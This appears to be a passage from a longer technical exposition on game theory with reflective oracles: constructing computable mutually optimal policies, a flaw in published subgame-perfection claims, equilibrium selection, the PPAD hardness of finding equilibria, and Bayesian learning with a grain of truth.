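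An agent with more than two actions compares the first two, then compares the chosen action with the third, and so on. In rock-paper-scissors, all three actions are equally good in equilibrium. The oracle can give each a probability of 1/3 by choosing evenly between rock and paper, then choosing scissors over that action with probability 1/3.

Each comparison program varies one agent's action and keeps the other agents' programs fixed, even if one of them is an exact copy of that agent's. Two copies of such an agent therefore defect in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is better whatever the other copy does. Fallenstein and colleagues describe this way of choosing as causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes. They compare the oracle's consistency conditions to a test that James Joyce and Allan Gibbard call self-ratification, which an action passes if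 it is still the best one after the agent takes into account that it is choosing it. In matching pennies against an accurate predictor, showing heads fails this test, but tossing a coin passes.

### From the game to the subjective environment

Leike and colleagues extend the result to policies over unlimited time. For any game that a program with a reflective oracle can compute, there are mutually optimal policies that programs with the same oracle can compute. The theorem assumes finitely many actions and percepts, rewards between 0 and 1, and discount weights whose values and sums a program can calculate. Wyeth and colleagues give a more detailed proof in three steps. The case of two agents is enough to explain it.

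We construct a program for agent 1's subjective environment from programs for the game and for agent 2's policy. If agent 1 has history h and takes action a, the probability that its next percept is e is W(h, a, e)/W(h). W(h, a, e) and W(h) are both sums over the finitely many histories agent 2 might have had, and each term is a product of agent 2's action probabilities and the game's percept probabilities. We can therefore estimate the ratio if we can estimate these probabilities.

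We use the oracle to find agent 2's action probabilities by repeatedly halving an interval. This requires only the text of agent 2's program, which we never run, so there is no infinite regress.

Suppose the game is an ordinary program that uses coin tosses. Running it on every sequence of tosses up to some length gives a lower bound for the probability of each percept. Since the probabilities add up to 1, these lower bounds also give upper bounds. If there are two percepts and the lower bounds are 0.58 and 0.41, the first has a probability between 0.58 and 0.59. Longer sequences make the bounds tighter.

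### Optimal actions and ties

The second step is to construct a program for an optimal policy in this environment. To estimate the value of an action, the program looks a fixed number of rounds ahead and works backwards, averaging over percepts and choosing the best action in each round. It can weight each reward by the joint probability of the percepts that lead to it and divide by W(h) only at the end, so that future percepts with probability zero contribute nothing. Rewards are between 0 and 1, so ignoring later rounds causes an error of at most the remaining discount weight, which we can make as small as we like by looking further ahead.

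The program can't reliably choose the best action by comparing estimated values. If two actions have exactly the same value, no estimate is accurate enough to establish this, so a program that waits until one action is clearly better never acts. If it stops at a fixed accuracy instead, it may choose a slightly worse action. We can't dismiss ties as rare, because an agent that randomizes in equilibrium has to be exactly indifferent between the actions it randomizes over.

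The oracle solves this problem as it did for a single choice. If V(α) and V(β) are the values of two actions after the current history, on a scale from 0 to 1, we need a comparison program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2.

A program that can only estimate the values can still do this exactly. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, one digit at a time, and improves its estimates until it is clear whether the number is below or above this probability. It outputs 1 if below and 0 if above. If the number is 0.3, for instance, the program only needs to establish whether V(α) − V(β) is greater than −0.4. It runs forever only if the random number exactly equals the probability, and this happens with probability zero.

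The agent asks the oracle whether the comparison program outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and takes α if the answer is yes and β if it is no. This policy is optimal, and it randomizes only when α and β are tied and the oracle randomizes its answer. Leike and colleagues note that deterministic optimal policies also exist, but programs with a reflective oracle typically can't compute them. To do so, a program would have to break a given tie the same way every time, and the oracle may give different answers to the same question.

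### Programs that contain one another's text

We now have a procedure that turns any program for agent 2 into an optimal program for agent 1, and another that turns any program for agent 1 into an optimal program for agent 2. The last step is to find two programs, each optimal against the other. Stephen Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem makes this possible. For any program G that takes a text as input, there is a program R that does whatever G does when given the text of R.

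To construct R, let s(x) be the text of the program "run x on the input x", for any program text x. Let D be a program that takes a text x, computes s(x), and runs G on it. Then R is the program "run D on the input D", whose text is s(D). When we run R, D takes its own text as input, computes s(D), and so runs G on the text of R.

Wyeth and colleagues apply the theorem to a single program with an additional input i, which specifies which agent the program acts as. The program obtains its own text and, by setting i to 1 or 2, the text of each agent's program. It then uses the first two steps to construct an optimal policy for agent i and follows that policy.

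The oracle has a cutoff for each possible output of agent 2's program, whether or not that program halts. Agent 1's program can therefore treat these cutoffs as action probabilities and choose an action without running agent 2's program. Agent 2's program does the same, so both programs halt, and the proof doesn't have to assume this in advance. If a program halts with probability 1, its cutoffs are its true output probabilities, so each program is optimal given what the other actually does. This completes the proof except for the case where W(h) is zero.

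### Why the proof needs two fixed points

The recursion theorem is a fixed-point theorem. For any computable way of transforming programs, some program behaves like its transformed version. The theorem doesn't require continuity or convexity, because running forever counts as a behavior. Suppose the transformation turns each program into one that runs the original and outputs the opposite. Some program must behave like its transformed version, but no output is its own opposite, so this program never outputs anything.

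The recursion theorem alone therefore gives two programs that contain each other's text, but doesn't ensure that they ever act. In matching pennies, two deterministic programs cannot both predict each other correctly and play best responses.

The oracle alone isn't enough either, because it ensures that all programs have consistent output probabilities but doesn't provide two programs that refer to each other. Without the recursion theorem, we could only write a best response to a program we already had, then a best response to that one, and so on. If agent 1 starts with "always heads", agent 2's best response is "always tails", agent 1's best response to that is also "always tails", and agent 2's next one is "always heads". Each new program refers only to the one before it, so no two refer to each other.

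With both theorems, we don't need a new topological argument for each game. The fixed point that defines the oracle already contains consistent answers about all programs, including any pair the recursion theorem produces.

### The construction in the concession game

To apply the construction to the concession game, we first rescale the rewards from −1, 0 and 3 to 0, 1/4 and 1. Each agent must receive 1/4 in every round after the game ends, because 1/4 now represents the old reward of 0. If they received 0 instead, they would have a reason to prolong the game, and the probability of the other agent conceding above which staying is better than conceding would fall from 1/4 to 1/31.

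We also multiply values by 0.1, so that a reward of 1 in every round is worth 1. Conceding is then worth 1/4. If agent 1 stays and agent 2 concedes, agent 1 gets 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/4 = 0.325. If both stay, agent 1 gets nothing in this round and 0.9 times the value of continuing.

| Chance that agent 2 concedes in each round | Value of staying | Value of conceding | Chance that agent 1's comparison program outputs 1 | Oracle's answer |
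|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.295 | 0.25 | 0.523 | stay |
| 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | either |
| 1/10 | 0.235 | 0.25 | 0.4925 | concede |

In the symmetric solution, the oracle answers "stay" with probability 3/4 to both agents in every round. Each agent then concedes with probability 1/4, so both comparison programs output 1 exactly half the time, which allows the oracle to randomize its answers this way.

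The values in the table are all close together, but this doesn't hinder the agents, because the oracle distinguishes a probability of 0.4925 from 1/2 as reliably as it distinguishes 0 from 1. The number of rounds a comparison program has to look ahead depends on its random number. In the symmetric solution, 59 rounds are always enough if that number is 0.499.

Each question includes the history, so the oracle can give different answers in different rounds. In the alternating solution, it answers "stay" with probability 17/36 to the agent that may concede in the current round and always answers "stay" to the other. The agents' programs are the same in both solutions.

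### Approximation by ordinary programs

In a game with two actions, each action probability is the probability of one of the oracle's answers. With more actions, it is a sum of products of such probabilities. If we use the limit-computable oracle, an ordinary program can therefore produce a sequence of guesses for each action probability that converges to the correct value. As Leike and colleagues conclude, every computable game has mutually optimal policies that are limit computable.

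This result is stronger than the existence theorems for policies in general, which leave open whether any program can even approximate the solution. It also compares well with some single-agent settings, where Leike and colleagues note that optimal policies may not be limit computable if programs can only approximate the environment's probabilities from below.

An ordinary program still can't follow the policies exactly, because in each round it has to act on its current guess.

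### Whether the equilibrium is subgame perfect

Leike et al. and Wyeth et al. both claim that the policies form a subgame perfect equilibrium, but their proofs don't fully support this. Neither paper relates the following problem to the claim or discusses the repairs.

The claim is correct when an agent departs from its own policy, because this doesn't make W(h) zero in its own subjective environment. But if agent 1 departs from its policy, W(h) can be zero in agent 2's subjective environment, and the formula for the next percept then gives 0/0.

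Wyeth and colleagues justify the first step of the proof by saying that "uniformly continuous operations" produce the subjective environment from the game and the policies, but division is not continuous at zero. A program that follows the formula refines its estimate of W(h) until the estimate is clearly above zero, which never happens when W(h) is zero. Agent 2's comparison program therefore never halts, and the oracle may give any answer to agent 2's question.

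This can produce a Nash equilibrium that isn't subgame perfect. Suppose the agents have these policies in the concession game:

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | concedes | stays |
| 2 | stays | concedes with probability 1/3 |
| 3 and later | concedes | stays |

Agent 1's policy is optimal after every history. From round 3 on, agent 1 should concede because agent 2 never will. In round 2, staying is worth 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 = 1/3 in the original units, which is better than conceding. Staying in round 1 is worth −1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = −0.7, so agent 1 should concede immediately. Agent 2 then gets the prize in the first round, so its policy is optimal from the start. The policies therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

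But if agent 1 unexpectedly stays in round 1, agent 2 should not concede in round 2. Agent 1 will stay once more and then concede, so staying is worth −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7 to agent 2. Agent 2's policy is therefore mistaken to concede with probability 1/3. The construction doesn't rule out this mistake, because agent 2's comparison program for round 2 divides by zero.

The claim can be read more generously, because the oracle can also fill in the missing percept probabilities when an environment's program never halts. Agent 2's policy would then be optimal given these probabilities. However, the probabilities need not agree with agent 1's actual policy, or even with the rules of the game, so this optimality is weaker than subgame perfection.

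We can repair the proof under perfect monitoring and without private percepts by removing the division. Agent 2's program then only has to multiply the probability of agent 1's next action by the probability of the percept that follows. All comparison programs halt with probability 1, and the policies are optimal after every history. The claim therefore holds for the concession game, for chess, and for all repeated games in which everyone sees all actions. In the example, the oracle would have to answer "stay" to agent 2 in round 2.

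If agents have private information, the usual definition of a subgame often makes the claim of subgame perfection trivial. A subgame can begin only at a point where all agents know what has happened so far. In many card games, there is no such point after the deal, so the whole game is the only subgame and every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect.

To show that agents with private information act optimally after every possible history, we can add random mistakes to the game. In each round, the game replaces each agent's action with a random one with probability ε, and the agent observes which action it actually took. If ε is rational, this new game is also computable, so the theorem applies to it. W(h) is positive for every history that the new game allows, so the policies are optimal after all of them, but in the new game rather than the original one. Some sequential equilibrium of the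 original game is a limit of such policies as ε goes to zero, but the compactness proof doesn't provide a program for the limit.

### Best responses that no ordinary program can compute

Ordinary programs don't always have best responses that are also ordinary programs. According to *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020), John Nachbar and William Zame proved in 1996 that some computable policies have best responses but no computable ones. Their result covers a class of discounted games that resemble the prisoner's dilemma, and it requires the policies to be subgame perfect.

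A simpler game shows how this can happen. We number all programs that use neither coin tosses nor an oracle. In round n, agent 1 guesses whether the nth program outputs 0 or 1. Each round, agent 2 runs every program for one more step, and it reserves infinitely many rounds for each program. If a program outputs the number that agent 1 guessed, agent 2 gives agent 1 a gift in the next round reserved for that program. Agent 1 gets a reward of 1 for each gift and nothing otherwise. Agent 2's policy is computable, and it is also optimal if giving gifts doesn't reduce agent 2's reward.

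A best response for agent 1 has to guess correctly for every program that outputs 0 or 1. Suppose agent 1's policy were an ordinary deterministic program. We could then use the recursion theorem to write a second program that simulates the game up to the round in which agent 1 guesses the second program's output, and then outputs the other number. Agent 1 would guess wrongly and lose a gift, so its policy wouldn't be a best response. Randomizing doesn't help, because the second program could estimate the probabilities of the two guesses and output the one that seems less likely. Agent 1 would still guess wrongly with positive probability.

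With a reflective oracle, agent 1's task is easy. Agent 1 asks the oracle whether the nth program outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and guesses 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. If the program never halts, the answer is arbitrary, but there is no gift to lose. More generally, the second step of the proof shows that if a program with the oracle can compute a policy, another program with the same oracle can compute a best response to it, at least after histories where W(h) is positive.

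An ordinary program can also come close to a best response here, because of discounting. In round n, it can run the nth program for n + 44 steps and guess 0 if there is no output yet. Any gift it loses is then at least 44 rounds away, so with γ = 0.9 the total loss is less than one percent of the highest possible value.

Without discounting, even approximate best responses may not be computable. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with average rewards, Vicki Knoblauch found a computable policy that has best responses, none of which are computable. Lance Fortnow and Duke Whang strengthened her result with a policy computable in polynomial time. For every ε above 0, no computable response to this policy eventually stays within ε of the optimum.

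## Several solutions, and the difficulty of finding one

The existence theorems guarantee that a game has a solution, but they don't determine which one the agents will play if there are several. In the concession game, suppose each agent chooses one of the three constant-probability solutions and follows its own part of it. The table gives the resulting values, with agent 1's first.

| | Agent 2 concedes at once | Agent 2 never concedes | Agent 2 concedes with probability 1/4 |
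|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 never concedes** | **3, 0** | −10, −10 | 0, −2.3 |
| **Agent 1 concedes at once** | 0, 0 | **0, 3** | 0, 2.25 |
| **Agent 1 concedes with probability 1/4** | 2.25, 0 | −2.3, 0 | **0, 0** |

Only the three pairs in bold are solutions. If both agents choose at random among the solutions, each loses about 0.78 on average, although no solution gives either agent less than 0.

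In finite two-person games with opposite interests, an agent's part in any solution guarantees it the value of the game, so combining parts from different solutions also gives a solution. In other games, the agents need some common way of selecting a solution.

### Selection by a shared oracle

A shared reflective oracle determines, before the game begins, which solution the players will reach. For example, a program can query the oracle on whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 exceeds 1/2, then output the answer. It may output 1 never, half the time or always, depending only on which oracle it has.

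Agents in a game are in the same position, since every Nash equilibrium in Fallenstein and colleagues' single-round games comes from some reflective oracle. The definition of an oracle doesn't favour one equilibrium over another. The limit-computable algorithm does arrive at a particular oracle, but which one depends on arbitrary details. Suppose the first question on its list is about the program that copies the oracle's answer. If the algorithm tries lower values first, it keeps 0, because 0 passes every test. If it tries higher values first, it keeps 1.

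Suppose the two agents in the concession game have different oracles. Agent 1's oracle comes from the solution in which agent 1 wins, and agent 2's from the one in which agent 2 wins. Each agent's oracle predicts that the other agent will concede, so both stay forever and get −10. Each oracle is right about programs that use it, but the other agent's program uses a different oracle. The agents therefore avoid this outcome only because we assumed they share an oracle.

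Wyeth and colleagues concede that this assumption is critical and hard to justify for separate players. They consider it sensible for a single agent that predicts its own behaviour, since it can use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment. More speculatively, they suggest that members of a common culture, or subagents within one mind, might share an oracle.

A common culture helps people coordinate, for example on which side of the road to drive. But such a convention would select a solution even if nobody had an oracle. The suggestion therefore explains how people might play the same solution, but not why they would use an oracle to do so. The argument is stronger for subagents, because whatever produces the whole system could give all its parts the same predictor.

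### Symmetry, risk and public signals

One alternative is to require agents in identical positions to use the same policy. In the concession game, this selects the solution in which both concede with probability 1/4, which is worth 0 to each. The requirement doesn't always select a single solution, though. If two drivers each choose a side of the road, "both left" and "both right" both satisfy it.

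John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed another criterion, risk dominance, in their 1988 book on equilibrium selection. Suppose two hunters each choose between stag and hare. A hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does. A stag is worth 4 to each if both hunt it, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets 0. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are solutions.

For each solution, we multiply the amounts that each agent would lose if only that agent departed from it. A hunter loses 4 − 3 = 1 by leaving the stag solution and 3 − 0 = 3 by leaving the hare solution, so the products are 1 and 9. The hare solution is risk dominant because its product is larger. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose stag or hare would also choose hare, since it is worth 3 and stag is worth 2 on average.

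However, both hunters would be better off with the stag solution. Harsanyi and Selten's theory gave priority to a solution that is better for everyone, but in 1995 Harsanyi proposed a new theory that relied on risk dominance instead. Theorists who agree on what counts as a solution can still disagree about which one to select.

Suppose the agents in the concession game can only stay for ever or concede at once. When both prizes are 3, the product is 3 × 10 = 30 for each solution in which one agent wins, so neither is risk dominant. If agent 1's prize rises to 9, the product is 9 × 10 = 90 for the solution in which agent 1 wins and still 30 for the other. Risk dominance thus favours the agent with more to gain. This seems more plausible than the solution in which both agents randomize, where the agent with more to gain is more likely to concede.

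The agents could also use a public signal, such as a fair coin flip that both see before the game. Suppose agent 2 concedes after heads and agent 1 concedes after tails. Neither can gain by departing from this rule, and each has an expected payoff of 1.5. This is better than the symmetric solution without a coin and just as fair. The reflective oracle can't replace the coin, because its answers to separate calls are independent, even when two agents ask the same question.

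This is an example of a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A device draws a profile of actions and shows each agent only its own action, and no agent can gain by disobeying. But the agents still have to agree on the device. If each thinks that heads means the other will concede, both stay after heads and both concede after tails.

### When every solution is bad

Selection can't help if the only solution is bad for everyone. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. If they repeat the game forever with γ = 0.9, there are also cooperative solutions, such as both cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. Continued cooperation gives each player a discounted total of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, while defecting gives 4 now and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total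 of 13. But always defecting is still a solution, and a shared oracle may select it.

Stuart Armstrong tried to get better outcomes by changing the programs that use the oracle. His program uses the oracle to estimate the probability that each player cooperates. If a small change in both probabilities would benefit both players, the program shifts its own probability slightly in that direction instead of choosing a best response. The oracle has to predict the program's behaviour including this shift, so its answers can be consistent only when no such improvement is left, apart from a small error.

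If player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q, player 1's expected payoff is 1 − p + 3q. Raising both probabilities by d gives each player 2d more. Two copies of the program can therefore settle on probabilities only if at least one copy always cooperates.

A program that always defects can easily exploit this first version, which always cooperates against it and gets 0. Armstrong's improved version defects if its expected payoff is clearly below 1, the amount it can guarantee itself. When two copies of it play each other, one cooperates for certain and the other cooperates with probability at least 1/3. The programs can also require a higher payoff, but this is risky. Their payoffs add up to at most 6, so if both require at least 3.5, no outcome satisfies both, and they may both end up defecting.

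Small joint improvements aren't always enough either. If both hunters in the two-person stag hunt choose hare, slightly raising both probabilities of hunting stag makes both worse off, so the programs can get stuck there. The programs also aren't mutually optimal in the prisoner's dilemma, because each could gain by defecting if the other's probabilities stayed fixed. They reach better outcomes there because they don't have to play best responses.

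### Searching for a solution

Suppose we only want to find some solution, and don't mind which. A natural method is to start with any pair of actions and let both agents keep switching to their best responses. In matching pennies, where agent 1 wants the coins to match, this gives:

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | heads | heads |
| 1 | heads | tails |
| 2 | tails | tails |
| 3 | tails | heads |
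| 4 | heads | heads |

The agents return to their starting point after four steps and repeat the cycle forever. This method is certain to work only in special cases, such as when the best-response map is a contraction.

For two players, we can instead try every possibility for which actions each player uses with positive probability. Each player must be indifferent between the actions it uses, which gives linear equations for the other player's probabilities. We solve these equations and check that no unused action is better. Matching pennies has only nine possibilities, but a game with 50 actions per player has more than 10³⁰.

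Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if its running time is at most some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. Trying all combinations isn't efficient in this sense, because giving each player one more action multiplies the number of combinations by about four.

### A path that must have another end

We can base a more systematic search on the proof of Brouwer's theorem. Suppose a player has three actions, so that its mixed strategies form a triangle, and let f be a continuous map from this triangle to itself. We cut the triangle into many small ones and label each of their corners with an action (1, 2 or 3) that has positive probability at that point and whose probability f doesn't increase. Such an action always exists, because if f increased every positive probability, the total would exceed 1.

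If a small triangle has all three labels, then for each action there is a corner at which f doesn't increase that action's probability. The corners are close together and f is continuous, so f can't increase any of the three probabilities by much anywhere in the triangle. Since the probabilities sum to 1, f can't decrease any of them by much either. Every point in the triangle is therefore almost fixed.

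To find such a triangle, we think of the small triangles as rooms. An edge is a door if its ends are labeled 1 and 2. A room with all three labels has one door, a room with only the labels 1 and 2 has two, and every other room has none.

Doors to the outside can exist only on the side where action 3 has probability 0, because each of the other sides lacks label 1 or label 2. The labels along this side begin with 1 and end with 2, so they change an odd number of times, and the number of outside doors is odd. We enter through one of them and leave each room by its other door. We can never return to a room, because both of its doors are already on our path. So the path ends either outside or in a room with only one door. Each path that ends outside uses two outside doors. Since the number of these doors is odd, at least one path ends in a room with all three labels.

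The search always succeeds, but it can take a very long time. If we divide each side of the triangle into 1,000 parts, we get a million rooms. For a player with 11 actions, the same division gives 10³⁰ rooms.

In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined a class of problems, PPAD, that captures this kind of search. The class is defined using a network of 2ⁿ points, each with at most one arrow in and at most one arrow out. A short program computes the neighbours of any point. We know one point that has an arrow out but none in, and we have to find another point with exactly one arrow. There must be one, because the path from the known point can't go on for ever or run into itself. But if n = 100 and we follow a billion arrows per second, reaching the end could take 40 trillion years.

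PPAD contains all problems that we can efficiently translate into this one. A problem is PPAD-hard if we can efficiently translate every problem in PPAD into it, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to PPAD. An efficient method for one PPAD-complete problem would therefore give efficient methods for all of them. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved this.

### How hard it is to find a Nash equilibrium

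Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, credit this result to Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou and to Chen, Deng and Teng. With more players, finding an ε-Nash equilibrium for very small ε is PPAD-complete. An exact equilibrium in these games may require irrational probabilities, as in Nash's poker example, so a program can't always write it as a list of fractions.

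To prove hardness, we have to turn any network of arrows into a game. We can do this with small groups of players, similar to the copy players in Fallenstein and colleagues' game, which have to choose an action with the same probability as another player. Other groups can force one probability to be the sum of two others, for example. By combining such groups, we can make a game carry out a whole calculation, and we can then find the end of a path from the game's equilibria.

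A reflective oracle doesn't avoid this difficulty. Its answers to the agents' questions determine a Nash equilibrium, so an efficient method for finding suitable answers for every game would also find equilibria efficiently.

It can be even harder to find a solution with a particular property. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed that it is NP-hard to determine whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that gives a player at least a certain payoff. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions we can check efficiently, which includes all of PPAD. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) concerns a milder requirement, that the equilibrium have index +1. In most games, each equilibrium has an index of +1 or −1, and the indices add up to 1. If the agents in the concession game can only stay for ever or concede at once, the two solutions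 in which one agent wins have index +1, and the solution in which both randomize has index −1. Finding an equilibrium with index +1 corresponds to finding a point with an arrow in but none out, and the start of another path doesn't count.

Rough approximations are easier to find. Player 1 picks any action, player 2 picks a best response to it, and player 1 picks a best response to that. Player 1 then plays its two actions with equal probability, while player 2 always plays its one action. Half the time, player 1 plays a best response to player 2's action. The other half, it plays the action to which player 2's action is a best response. So if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, neither player can gain more than 1/2 on average by changing strategy.

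Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the best efficient method for two players guarantees that neither can gain more than about 0.31 by changing strategy. They also show that such guarantees probably can't extend to every number of players. For every ε below 1, there is a number of players for which no efficient deterministic algorithm finds an ε-Nash equilibrium of every game, even if the algorithm may leave a fixed fraction of the players, less than 1, unsatisfied.

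This result assumes that following the path takes nearly exponential time in the worst case. A related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is now in doubt. The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* reports that OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its AI system had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic has made a similar claim. Deng and colleagues note that the claimed improvements are too small to contradict their own assumption directly. The proof that finding equilibria is PPAD-complete needs neither assumption.

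### Policies over unlimited time

A discounted stochastic game with one state and γ = 0 is a single-round game, so finding stationary equilibria is at least as hard as finding Nash equilibria. *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) proves that finding approximate stationary equilibria is also in PPAD, and therefore PPAD-complete. In this sense, an unlimited number of rounds doesn't make the problem harder, as long as policies depend only on the state.

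Backward induction makes games in which players take turns easy to solve, but only if there is a last round. Hansen and Nie prove that finding a stationary equilibrium of a two-player discounted game is PPAD-complete even if only one player moves in each state. With rewards between 0 and 1, the problem is still PPAD-hard if the players accept a loss of up to about 0.0006. In some three-player games of this kind, every stationary equilibrium involves irrational numbers.

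The conditions for a coarse correlated equilibrium are weaker than those for a correlated equilibrium. Each agent decides whether to obey the device before hearing its recommendation, and none can gain by ignoring the device. In a single round, these conditions are linear inequalities in the probabilities of the action profiles, so we can find such an equilibrium efficiently. This does not establish that we can also do so over unlimited time.

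Coarse correlated equilibria are probably hard to find if the correlating device must use a stationary policy, meaning that it follows the same rule whenever play returns to a state. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, prove that finding even an approximate one is PPAD-hard, including when there are only two players and they take turns. Only one player acts in each state of such a game, so there are no actions to correlate within a state, and the problem is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. The result needs no further assumptions if the players must have no reason to depart in any state. If this is required only at the start of play, the proof for a fixed error relies on a conjecture, although Deng and colleagues mention an OpenAI preprint that reports a proof of it.

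Computing a coarse correlated equilibrium can be hard even when the agents do not take turns. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) covers games in which one player controls all changes of state while both players affect the rewards. The agents' actions can be correlated in these games, but the problem is still PPAD-complete. Farina and colleagues conclude that a proof of existence by contraction is unlikely here, because it would place the problem in a class that most researchers believe to be easier.

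The problem can be solved efficiently if the policy may change over time. We cut the game off after many rounds and use backward induction, finding a coarse correlated equilibrium for each state in each round. In Farina and colleagues' games, it also helps to let the device make one random draw at the start that affects the whole game. A stationary policy is harder to find than these alternatives, even though it looks simpler, because the choice in each state has to fit the later choices in the same state.

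| | Single round | Stationary policies | Policies that change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | PPAD-complete for two players | PPAD-complete to approximate | at least as hard as for a single round |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | efficient | PPAD-hard to approximate | efficient to approximate |

### Equilibrium as a prediction

The hardness results give a reason to doubt economists' frequent prediction that people will play an equilibrium. The computer scientist Kamal Jain remarked that if a laptop can't find a market's equilibrium, the market can't either. If agents could adjust their behaviour in a way that quickly led to an equilibrium in every game, we could simulate that process on a computer and find equilibria efficiently. So if no efficient method exists, the agents can't have one either.

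The argument applies only to methods meant to work in every game. PPAD-hardness concerns the worst case, and the games in the proofs are artificial. We solved the concession game by hand, and linear programming efficiently solves finite two-person games in which the players have opposite interests, at least if we can list all the strategies. (*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that if a player forgets its own earlier moves, even determining whether it can secure a given payoff is NP-hard.) Predicting an equilibrium may therefore be reasonable in a game whose structure makes one easy to find.

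The difficulty of finding an equilibrium also doesn't prevent agents from staying at one. In a single-round game with a complete table of payoffs, each agent can easily check whether its strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. If a tradition or a mediator supplies the equilibrium, nobody has to search for it. The hardness results don't affect the claim that a solution exists, or the use of a solution as a standard for judging whether behaviour is rational.

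Even players with unlimited computing power may be unable to find an equilibrium efficiently, because they would have to exchange too much information. Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein studied players who at first know only their own payoffs. They proved that no way of adapting to earlier play leads efficiently to even an approximate Nash equilibrium in every game, as Quanta Magazine's *In Game Theory, No Clear Path to Equilibrium* (2017) reports. With 100 players and two actions each, one player's payoff table has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, and the equilibrium may depend on a great many of them. Unlike the argument from PPAD, this proof requires no unproved assumption about which problems are hard.

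The computer scientist Noam Nisan concludes in the same article that anyone who expects a particular game to reach equilibrium easily has to justify that expectation. For a large market, this means explaining how the agents find a solution at all. In the concession game, the solutions are easy to find, but one still has to explain why both agents would choose the same one.

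## Agents that must learn one another's policies

In the constructions so far, each agent knew the other agents' policies, or at least the text of their programs. An agent that meets strangers knows neither, but it can start with a prior, which gives a probability to each policy the others might have. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it sees their actions, and acts optimally given its current beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues remark that a rock-paper-scissors player who has often seen an opponent choose rock would choose paper, instead of randomizing evenly as the equilibrium requires.

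### From policies to classes of policies

Priors remove the circularity in the policies' definitions. Each agent's policy depends on its own prior rather than on the other agent's policy, so each agent solves an ordinary single-agent problem.

But the priors may exclude the policies that the agents actually follow. Suppose each agent in the concession game thinks it equally likely that the other concedes with probability 1/2 in every round or never concedes. Each is then in the position of the agent whose opponent had seen a secret coin toss, and should stay for at most one round. So if both stay in the first round, both concede for certain in the second, although each expected the other to do so with probability 1/6. Neither policy in the priors concedes for certain in the second round.

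The agents could add the missing policy to their priors, but this might change their optimal policies again. The circularity now applies to the class of policies that the agents consider possible, rather than to single policies. This class has to contain the optimal policies of agents whose priors cover it. Finding a reasonably large class with this property is called the grain of truth problem, because each agent's prior would then give the other agents' actual policies at least a small positive probability.

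The policies of a single Nash equilibrium form such a class, but an agent that considers only one policy for each opponent has nothing to learn. The class of all policies also contains every optimal policy, but a prior can give positive probability to only countably many policies.

### What a grain of truth achieves

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that agents with a grain of truth learn to predict one another and end up close to an equilibrium. Their theorem has these conditions:

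- The agents repeat the same single-round game forever and discount later rewards.
- Every agent sees all past actions and knows its own payoffs, though not necessarily the others'.
- Each agent has independent beliefs about the policies of the others, and its own policy is optimal given these beliefs.
- If the actual policies give some set of infinite histories a positive probability, so do each agent's beliefs. A grain of truth guarantees this.

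The conclusion is that for every ε > 0, with probability 1, there is a time after which the agents play almost as they would in some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

If the policies are deterministic, it is easy to see why the agents learn to predict each other's actions. Suppose agent 1's prior gives agent 2's true policy probability 1/100. Whenever agent 2 takes an action that agent 1 gave a probability below 1/2, Bayes' rule more than doubles the probability agent 1 gives the true policy. That probability never falls and can't exceed 1, so this can happen at most six times.

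If the true policy randomizes, a similar argument with logarithms limits the forecasting errors. With two actions, the squared errors add up to at most ln(100)/2 ≈ 2.3 on average. Agent 1's forecast is therefore wrong by more than 0.1 in at most 230 rounds on average, however long the game lasts.

Once the forecasts are accurate, each agent plays a best response to beliefs that fit what it observes. The agents are then approximately in a subjective equilibrium, which under perfect monitoring leads to nearly the same play as some Nash equilibrium.

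### A class that closes on itself

Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example of a class with a grain of truth for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The class consists of policies called grim triggers. The policy gₙ cooperates for n rounds and then defects forever, but if either player defects earlier, it defects from the next round on. The policy g∞ cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever.

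Suppose agent 1 is certain that agent 2 has one of these policies but unsure which. Once either agent defects, agent 2 will defect forever, so agent 1 should too. Until then, agent 1 only has to decide when to defect if neither agent has yet. So some grim trigger is optimal for agent 1, whatever its prior.

For example, let γ = 0.9 and use the earlier payoffs, where a player gets 3 if the other cooperates and another 1 if it defects. Suppose both agents have cooperated for four rounds and agent 1 thinks agent 2 has either g₅ or g∞. As before, defecting now is worth 13, and cooperating until agent 2 defects is worth 30 against g∞. Against g₅, however, cooperating is worth only 3 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 11.1. Agent 1 should therefore defect now only if it gives g₅ a probability above about 0.90. Two such agents either cooperate forever or both defect from some round on.

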